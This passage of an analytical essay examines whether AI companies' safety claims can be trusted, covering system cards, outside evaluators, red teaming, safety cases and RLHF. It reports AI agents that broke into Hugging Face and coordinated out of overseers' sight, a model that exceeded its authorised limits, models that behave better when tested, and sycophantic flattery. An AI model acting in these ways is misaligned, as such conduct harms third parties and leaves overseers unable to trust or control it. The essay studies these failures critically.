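Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test that requires much less trust. It consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Since nobody knew the answers, there was no answer key for a sponsor to see or for Epoch to get wrong. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. If Lean accepts a proof, and the Lean version states the problem correctly, it makes no difference who paid for the test.

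### What outsiders can check in a system card

Safety tests rarely allow that kind of proof. AI companies describe many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish on new models, such as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. A card usually covers how often the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it deceives people, and how much it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Companies also use the cards to promote their models. OpenAI begins its card for o3 and o4-mini by saying that the models "excel at solving complex math, coding, and scientific challenges".

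Outsiders can repeat some of these tests. If the company publishes its questions and sells the model, anyone can ask the same questions and count the refusals, although the company may have updated the model in the meantime. Outsiders usually can't repeat tests on an unreleased version or one with its safeguards switched off, and they can't repeat tests whose questions the company keeps private. Companies often have a good reason to keep questions private, because a list of questions about making a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but readers then have to take the result on trust.

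They may also know little about how the company made the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, gives OpenAI zero for its account of which of its products supply training data.

Some measurements cover work that only the company can see. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so it was in effect using its product to assess that product's own work.

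The total for February was under 1%, which suggests that the models didn't often give Claude credit for work that people had led. If they tended to make that mistake, they would presumably have made it in February too. But this inference holds only if the ratings worked the same way in both months. Work that Claude and a researcher share is harder to classify than work that a researcher does alone, and there was probably more shared work by August. Outside raters could settle this by classifying a random sample of the tasks themselves, if Anthropic let them see it.

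### Results that stay inside the company

Readers of a system card also can't see the tests that the company left out. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that this problem is worse in technology than in most industries. Researchers outside an oil company can measure the climate themselves, but the data on how people use a social network or a chatbot belong mainly to the company that runs it. The company's own researchers usually need its permission to publish.

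Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Facebook had presumably tried other measures over the years, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company about one that failed. They think the bans were more likely the first measure that worked than the first one tried, though an outsider can't tell. They also note that hate speech was falling on other platforms at the time, so it might have fallen on Facebook without the bans.

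Even a company that publishes every study can influence the results by setting different standards for good and bad news. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. Meta, which owns Facebook, used a looser threshold of 10% in one study of its benefits for well-being. A study of the 2020 US election, which Meta worked on with outsiders, found that votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The probability of a result at least that large with no real effect was 1.5% before the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and 7.6% afterward. They therefore reported no significant effect, although the result would have counted as significant under the 10% threshold used in the well-being study.

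The correction was reasonable, since the study had tested many outcomes. The two studies may also have differed because different people ran them. But a reader who compared only their conclusions would think that Facebook improves well-being and doesn't affect elections, even though the evidence for an effect on the election may have been just as strong.

Announcing the method in advance is a weaker safeguard for AI safety tests than for drug trials. A drug company can't easily run a large trial in secret. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a social media company can try many designs privately and then announce the one it already knows will give a good result. An AI company can do the same with a safety test, and it would probably take only an afternoon.

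### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, as it later explained in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published its own findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

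OpenAI was in the best position to say when it discovered the problem and what it did next. But an explanation of why the agents acted as they did is more convincing from METR, which had no agents to sell. A company that sells agents would rather people think it set up one test badly than wonder whether its products cooperate without permission. It matters less who reported the numbers, because OpenAI would have had no reason to exaggerate how many of its agents took part.

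METR's report is still not fully independent of OpenAI. The agents ran in OpenAI's test, so METR presumably relied on OpenAI for many of the records of what the agents wrote and did. An outside investigator can interpret such records differently from the company, but may not notice if some are missing. Hugging Face's records of the attack would be a useful check, since OpenAI didn't control them.

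### Admissions and advertising

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face came after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack. The admission was embarrassing, which would normally make it more credible, but it did OpenAI less harm than it seemed to, as with Harris's confession after the police had found the cocaine.

Warnings that a model is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that brought artificial general intelligence, AI with the general abilities of a person. Someone who believed that would probably find the model more alarming and more worth paying for. Anthropic's figure of 26% could have the same two effects. Neither claim was clearly against the company's interest, so neither deserves the extra belief that a claim against interest would.

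A warning that a model doesn't do what it is told is different, since few customers want such a model. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon its planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from the release, at least for the time being, which is hard to see as advertising. Even the cynical explanation, that the company was avoiding the cost of another incident, assumes that the problem was real. The decision is little evidence, though, about whether the models already on sale are safe.

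### Whether evaluators depend on the companies

Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute are supposed to reduce the need to take a company's word. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that these evaluators aren't independent and that their work does more harm than good.

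The essay's main complaint is that the companies decide whether an evaluator can access a model before its release, for how long, and what the evaluator may say afterwards. It quotes METR's chief executive as saying in an interview that she "wouldn't want to describe" METR's early work as meaningful oversight, partly because METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no formal right to alert anyone to a danger. The essay also reports that insiders have said privately that they can't criticise the companies publicly without losing access. The insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this claim.

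The essay also points out that many evaluators used to work for the companies. For example, METR's chief executive had been at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the British institute's chief technology officer had led OpenAI's governance team. Evaluators who hope to go back might not want to offend a future employer. Even those who don't may share the companies' assumptions about what is worth testing.

Finally, the author thinks companies should bear the burden of showing that their research won't cause a catastrophe, but evaluators let them continue until someone else demonstrates a danger. The British institute itself says its tests are not meant to designate any system as "safe".

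Some commenters thought the essay overstated its case. One replied that expertise is rare, and that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand banks. This commenter thought it unfair to infer bad behaviour from someone's former employer and better to criticise particular decisions, but found the worry about losing access much more persuasive. On the burden of proof, the commenter noted that American drug companies didn't have to prove their products safe and effective until the law required it, a change that took decades of earlier regulation and a public scandal. Another commenter thought lawmakers would find it easier to require outside tests if organisations that could run them already existed.

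The reply about staff seems right. A former OpenAI employee can run a fair test, and readers who can see the test don't need to know where the tester used to work. Access is a more serious problem because it can affect which tests anyone gets to see. If a company stopped working with evaluators who embarrassed it, those who remained would tend to be more agreeable, even if each of them was honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same process in research funding, where an industry can support scientists who already hold convenient views without interfering in their work.

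The essay's author also has a stake in the matter, and says so. The essay advises donors to stop funding evaluations and suggests ControlAI as an alternative. That is a reason to check its claims about rival organisations. Several of these claims come from the organisations' own websites and are easy to look up.

The terms of a test may matter more than whether the company paid for it. An evaluator that is paid but can publish everything may be more useful to the public than an unpaid one that needs permission. In 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. METR, by contrast, had described work it did under confidentiality agreements, with no formal right to raise the alarm.

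### Embedded evaluators and audits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

An evaluator inside the company could deal with several of the problems above. They might test the model the company used for its announcement, such as the unreleased version of o3, and learn about tests left out of system cards. They could also take their own sample of the work that Anthropic's models had rated. Someone who gets access to a finished model for a few days before its release can't do any of this.

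But embedded evaluators would depend on the company even more than METR does now. The company could limit what they saw or end the arrangement, and they would work every day with the people whose work they judge. The promise is therefore worth much more if the evaluators can publish without permission, as Epoch could with Grok 4, and if the company can't choose replacements after a bad report. Without those protections, the evaluators could at least say publicly when the company had refused them something, so readers would know where to be suspicious.

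A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. The essay on evaluators objected that no regulation required outside audits. Illinois now has an audit law, which weakens that objection and gives evaluators authority that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. But requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor independent if the company can shop around for a lenient one, and it doesn't settle what the auditor should look for. An auditor who confirmed in 2025 that OpenAI wasn't training on FrontierMath would have answered the question everyone was asking, but might still have missed that a large share of the problems were faulty.

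## Red teaming and safety cases

AI companies have borrowed two older methods for finding faults that an ordinary test might miss. In red teaming, a group plays the adversary to find weaknesses in a plan or system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Red teaming comes from armies and intelligence agencies, and safety cases come from nuclear power, offshore oil and defence. Critics of the AI industry mostly admire the military and engineering versions rather than distrusting the methods because of their origins. They suspect AI companies of keeping the names while dropping what made the methods work.

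### Playing the enemy

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that Prussian officers played in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for their own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The NSA began using red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems. Independent evaluators attacked a system as an enemy might, and somebody then had to fix the weaknesses they found.

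Armed forces also used red teaming to test their own assumptions. In 1973 Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat, shortly before the Yom Kippur War began. Israeli intelligence then set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The US Defense Department created formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan.

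These red teams had several advantages besides the instruction to play the enemy. They knew who the enemy was. Their superiors had told them to disagree, so they could report bad news without seeming disloyal. They could examine a plan before anyone had approved it, when it was still easy to change. In the NSA's version, the findings also led to repairs. An organisation can easily copy the instruction without these advantages. Majumdar and colleagues show who adopted red teaming and why, but not how often it prevented a mistake.

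### How safe is safe enough

Safety cases developed in industries where one accident can kill many people. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore division of Britain's safety regulator, observed that industry and government often review their rules only after a major accident. On land, this was the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, and at sea it was the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended that operators show in a safety case that they had identified and controlled the hazards on each platform. Under the regulations that followed, nobody could operate a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

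The author of a safety case needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, credit the first formal work on this to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life, which he put at about 1 death a year per 10,000 people. He wanted designers to aim for 1 in 100 million. (The passage they quote also gives the second figure as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times as high. One advantage of stating a threshold as a number is that readers can catch a slip like this.)

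Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for a particular device. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every five years, and that each time it would kill a worker unless a valve released it. If the worker's risk of dying this way must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, the valve can fail at most once in 2,000 times:

0.2 per year × chance that the valve fails ≤ 0.0001 per year

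chance that the valve fails ≤ 0.0005, or 0.05%

Engineering standards sort these requirements into safety integrity levels.

| Level | Chance that the device fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The valve needs to meet level 3, and the safety case has to show, from tests and an analysis of how valves fail, that it will do so in this plant. The regulator can reject the argument and doesn't lose profits if the plant stays closed.

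Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. He thought that letting experts also decide how much risk other people should bear was a mark of an autocratic society.

### The loss of a Nimrod

Safety cases can also fail in the industries that developed them. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, a danger that design changes had introduced decades earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the government for two years and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

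BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence project team, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page about *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

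He later described what went wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Its authors presented it as complete in a PowerPoint presentation, although they had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks. One of these was the risk that destroyed XV230. Fuel and hot pipes lay close together in a bay with no fire suppression system.

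The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That is weaker evidence than it seems. If fatal fires of this kind happened at random once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 22% chance (e^−1.5) of going 30 years without one. The aircraft was also getting older, so its early record became less and less useful for judging its present condition.

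Several conditions that make a safety case useful were missing. The manufacturer was arguing for the safety of its own aircraft, together with a ministry that needed the aircraft to fly. The people who knew most about the aircraft's daily condition had no say. No separate regulator could reject the result, because Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority only after the review.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the procedure but not whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash, so these failings weren't unique to the military.

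Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. He also recommended moving the work from industry to the armed services and their regulator. His support is more persuasive than a consultant's would be, because he had spent two years documenting such a bad example. But it is still an expert's opinion, and we can't infer from it how many accidents safety cases have prevented.

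His own inquiry might have aroused suspicion because of its ties to the Ministry of Defence. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it was based on ministry premises and had some staff on loan from the ministry, but says its conclusions leave no doubt about its independence. This is a reasonable inference from the harsh conclusions, since an inquiry controlled by the ministry would have been unlikely to reach them. But they give less reassurance about any conclusions that suited the ministry.

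### What AI red teaming left out

In AI, red teaming usually means trying to make a model produce something harmful so that its developer can improve the safeguards. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest such exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues think this testing is useful but only a small part of what red teams used to do.

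Their main complaint is that AI red teams usually start work after a model has been built, when it is too late to ask whether building it was a good idea. They want a red team to start when someone first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. The team would then continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. It would examine the company's incentives and the system's users as well as the model.

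Suppose a hospital introduces a chatbot that reads patients' messages and books their appointments. A red team that searched for harmful outputs might discover that a user could trick the chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. But because an appointment time doesn't look harmful, the team might miss that the staff had stopped reading the messages themselves, so that a patient who described the early signs of a heart attack was booked for later in the week. A nurse on the red team might have foreseen this problem before anyone wrote any code.

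Majumdar and colleagues also think red teaming is merely a performance unless someone records each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix hasn't caused another. They add that researchers haven't agreed on what AI red teaming should cover or how to judge it, and that most of the testing is in English. The focus on English can matter a lot. DeepSeek's V3.1, for example, repeated misleading state narratives more often in Chinese than in English.

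Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI red teaming with a different original, the cybersecurity exercise in which a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. Trying odd prompts on a model is closer to what engineers call stress testing. But Majumdar and colleagues think cybersecurity had already narrowed red teaming too far by turning it into a contest to break things. They want it to be collaborative and free of blame, unlike Kriegsspiel, where the red side was trying to win.

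If the critics can't agree on which version was the original, departing from it can't be a fault in itself. They still have to show that the missing parts mattered, as the nurse would have in the hospital. The shared name can also mislead people. A customer who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its chatbot might think somebody tested whether the company would notice an attack.

### The co-option argument

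Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism". They argue that the companies use terms such as "safety case" in a weaker sense than engineers do, and so benefit from the reputation of standards they don't meet. They are most concerned about military uses of AI. An official who knows what a safety case means for an aircraft might approve an AI system because it has something called a safety case.

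The clearest example Khlaaf and Myers West give is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which describes setting a robustness target "based on a safety case". They object that this reverses the proper order, in which an earlier decision about how much risk is acceptable sets the target and the safety case shows that the system meets it. A valve maker who could write the safety case first and take the target from it could always choose a target the valve already meets.

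They also criticise the claims that companies propose to defend, such as that a model won't autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The companies haven't said what probability of these outcomes would be acceptable, or exactly what "undermine" and "catastrophe" mean. The claims also don't specify a use, although a chatbot might be safe enough for drafting letters but not for choosing military targets. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft.

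These criticisms seem largely right, and they don't depend on the companies' motives. Anyone can read DeepMind's phrase and compare it with the older practice. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the industry uses fear of an arms race with China to excuse weaker standards. That may explain why the terms changed, but the evidence is less direct. They also allow that the weakening may be inadvertent, which would leave the official just as badly informed as if it were deliberate.

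### Whether AI needs different methods

Defenders of the companies can reply that engineering methods won't work for AI without substantial changes. The valve calculation, for instance, assumes that dangerous pressure is no more likely when the valve is weak, but people who attack a chatbot look for its weaknesses. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the US models answered 8% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak. The failure rate in use could be far higher, because an attacker who finds a request that works can repeat it and share it with other people. The 8% figure is therefore not enough to assign the models level 1 from the table.

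Layered safeguards raise a similar problem. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both will fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). But if a model that has got past the first has a 50% chance of getting past the second, perhaps because it is trying to evade both, both will fail 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. Engineers already know that failures can have a common cause, but they don't usually have to deal with a component that plans to make the safeguards fail.

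Unlike a valve, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 product launches, has warned about this. He still wants AI companies to copy the redundant safeguards and careful planning of aviation and nuclear power, so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster.

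In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed as speculative much of the companies' concern about models' intentions. That view has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Whether or not the agents had intentions in any deep sense, a safety case for such a system has to cover the possibility that it will work around its safeguards.

So the reply gives good reasons to change how developers gather evidence and calculate risk, but not to leave out the threshold or the outside body that can say no. If anything, people need those more when the evidence is harder to interpret.

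Researchers have been trying to adapt safety cases to AI for some time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It defined "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, which raises the question of who decides what is unacceptable. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan re-examine the foundations of such safety cases. All three work at the University of York, where safety engineers had earlier raised concerns that Haddon-Cave shared. Haddon-Cave also quotes a warning, co-written by Habli, that diagrams of safety arguments can create "an illusion of truth". Some of the people adapting safety cases to AI therefore know how the older ones went wrong.

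### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on one of the most advanced ("frontier") models. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models become more capable.

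The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the proposal, developers would review the training data, track whether a model recognises tests, and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a training run would stop automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alarm in time. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

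Some of this restores what AI red teaming had lost. The guidelines include formal dissents, in which staff argue before a run that it will go wrong. This gives them the permission to disagree that military red teams had. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes how the company now has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems and reach the internet. This exercise has a well-defined adversary and tests the company's whole containment system rather than a model's answers, so it is closer to the NSA's original practice than a search for rude or dangerous replies is.

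OpenAI's approach also avoids one of the problems with the Nimrod safety case, since the people who write its safety cases should know the system well. But Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to come from the people who operated the aircraft, not the company that made it. During training, OpenAI is both operator and manufacturer, so its staff have an operator's knowledge of the system but also a manufacturer's reasons for wanting it judged safe.

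By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its own advisory group might review decisions about risk, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will test claims such as that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. That claim is precise enough for evidence to refute it, which is an improvement on promising no catastrophe. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so an assessor who refutes the claim can't stop a training run the way Britain's offshore regulator could refuse to let a platform operate.

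The September guidelines also leave out deployment, so a model could have an excellent safety case for its training and none for its use in a hospital. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks following the guidelines fully would greatly improve on present practice. But he doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list. The Nimrod's safety case is a good reason to share that worry, since the people who prepared it treated the work as box-ticking.

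InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Whenever a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may go, as Starr would have wanted, but they leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

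They suggest basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would measure ability, not risk. A regulator could use it to decide when a company has to produce a safety case, but would still need to know what counts as a good one. It would be like a rule that requires a safety case for every tank above a certain pressure but doesn't specify how often the valve may fail.

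thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body in early 2027. It could at least agree on a definition of a safety case and propose some numbers. Whether it could reject a safety case depends on how much power its members are willing to give it.

### Objections to the military origin

None of these critics rejects either method because of its military origin. Majumdar and colleagues want AI companies to learn more from military red teams. Khlaaf and Myers West are alarmed by the rush to put AI into weapons and intelligence work, but they take their standards partly from the US Defense Department and partly from Starr. Starr helped develop the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and thought President Truman had been right to use atomic weapons, but neither fact is a reason to doubt the arithmetic about the valve.

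The bigger danger here is the opposite mistake of trusting a method because of its origin. Khlaaf and Myers West are right to worry that the name "safety case" could persuade an official who hasn't examined the argument. But they come close to encouraging the same mistake when they call the older frameworks "time-tested". The Nimrod's safety case was a genuine military one, written for a real aircraft in a particular role, and it still missed the hazard that caused the fire.

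A better objection concerns what the military wanted from these methods. Red teams learned to look for what an enemy would do, so they may overlook harms that nobody intends, such as the one involving the patient's Thursday appointment. Starr observed that military organisations tend to put the survival of the state or regime ahead of the risk to each individual, so a risk threshold that suits an army could be wrong for a hospital. The methods' history helps people think of these objections, but the objections would be just as good if the methods had come from a university.

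Origin matters in a different way for the threshold. Tests can show whether a valve fails more than 0.05% of the time, whoever made it, but they can't show that 1 death a year per 10,000 people is acceptable, because that is a decision about how much danger some people may impose on others. Even if a company chose the same number a parliament would have chosen, the people at risk could still object that the company had no right to choose it for them.

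## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the research choices of AI companies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, which gives people outside the company a small say in how the model behaves. The company still decides whom to ask and how much weight to give their answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly because of concerns about safety, and companies later used it to turn language models into products. One of its best-known faults is that it can make chatbots flatter their users, as someone suspicious of companies that sell chatbots would expect.

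### Learning a reward from comparisons

A developer who uses RLHF to train a chatbot usually starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and goes through four steps:

1. Train the model on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. Have the model write two answers to the same request and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for many requests.
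3. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. Use a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO or DeepSeek's GRPO, to make the chatbot more likely to write answers that get high scores.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the rule is:

P(person prefers A) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

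Only the difference between the scores matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. Answer A explains why the plan will lose money, and answer B calls it inspired. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it predicts a 73% chance that a human rater will prefer A (e ÷ (e + 1)). The rater chooses B. The reward model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the rater's choice, which is 1.31 for B and would have been 0.31 for A. Training reduces the total error over all the comparisons, so this one pushes A's score down and B's up.

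If 60 out of 100 people choose the flattering answer, B, in cases like this, the error is smallest when B's score is about 0.41 higher than A's (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40). A chatbot that simply maximised its score would then flatter everyone, even though 40 of the 100 people chose the other answer. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the chatbot from its starting point, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

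### From backflips to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human feedback to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, typically within five seconds. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula but easy to recognise. The researchers hoped that telling machines what people want in this way would help reduce the danger of a machine pursuing a badly specified goal.

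The method's origin is only partly commercial. Google owned DeepMind, but OpenAI was a non-profit at the time. The rule for comparisons comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry, and Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach follows earlier research on learning from preferences. Their main contribution was making that approach work on much harder tasks with a practical amount of human time.

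OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and another team there later built the method into products. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

That success is the basis for the objection that RLHF served products more than safety. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic who says that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". The paper reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use people's preferences as a substitute. Relying on preferences suits a company that wants satisfied customers, but a customer can prefer an answer that is bad for them. Three of the paper's authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, so the complaint doesn't come only from outsiders.

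Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, defended the research in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge its actions and train it towards those they rate highly. This may fail when people can't tell what an action will lead to, or when a model behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave. But he thought researchers could hardly work on those problems before they had a basic version running. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical. More ambitious proposals, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

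Christiano also doubted that RLHF had mattered much commercially. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, because it was free, easy to use, and much better than the public expected. A commenter disagreed and pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved so badly that it seemed unsellable. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. OpenAI had released two similar models a few months apart, one with RLHF and one without. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, though they may have differed in other ways.

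Christiano's own interest could bias him either way. As an inventor, he might like to think that his method made ChatGPT possible, but as someone worried about AI, he might prefer to think that he hadn't sped up its development. A method can serve both commercial and safety purposes, since a chatbot that does what its user asks is easier to sell and in some respects safer.

### The flattering update

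On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, and it also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it. The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term in AI research for flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.)

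OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on the usual tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

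The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the version of ChatGPT OpenAI chose had done best in trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. Daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become the main measures of success under the head of ChatGPT.

OpenAI risked little by admitting the flattery, since users had already noticed it. Its admission that it had overruled its own testers is more credible, because this was embarrassing and harder for outsiders to discover. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it measured but did not say in its account how much return rates counted in the decision, so the newspaper's reporting is more useful on that point.

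Commercial interest seems to explain the release quite well. OpenAI benefits when people keep using ChatGPT, and it chose a version that they used more. Choosing updates this way is also a slow form of training, because a company that keeps only the changes that bring users back will gradually get a model that brings users back, for whatever reason. But this doesn't show that RLHF makes models flattering *because* companies developed it. The formula would have given the same result if an organization with no commercial interest had collected the votes of the 60 people who preferred the flattering answer.

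### Whether a non-commercial inventor would have met the same fault

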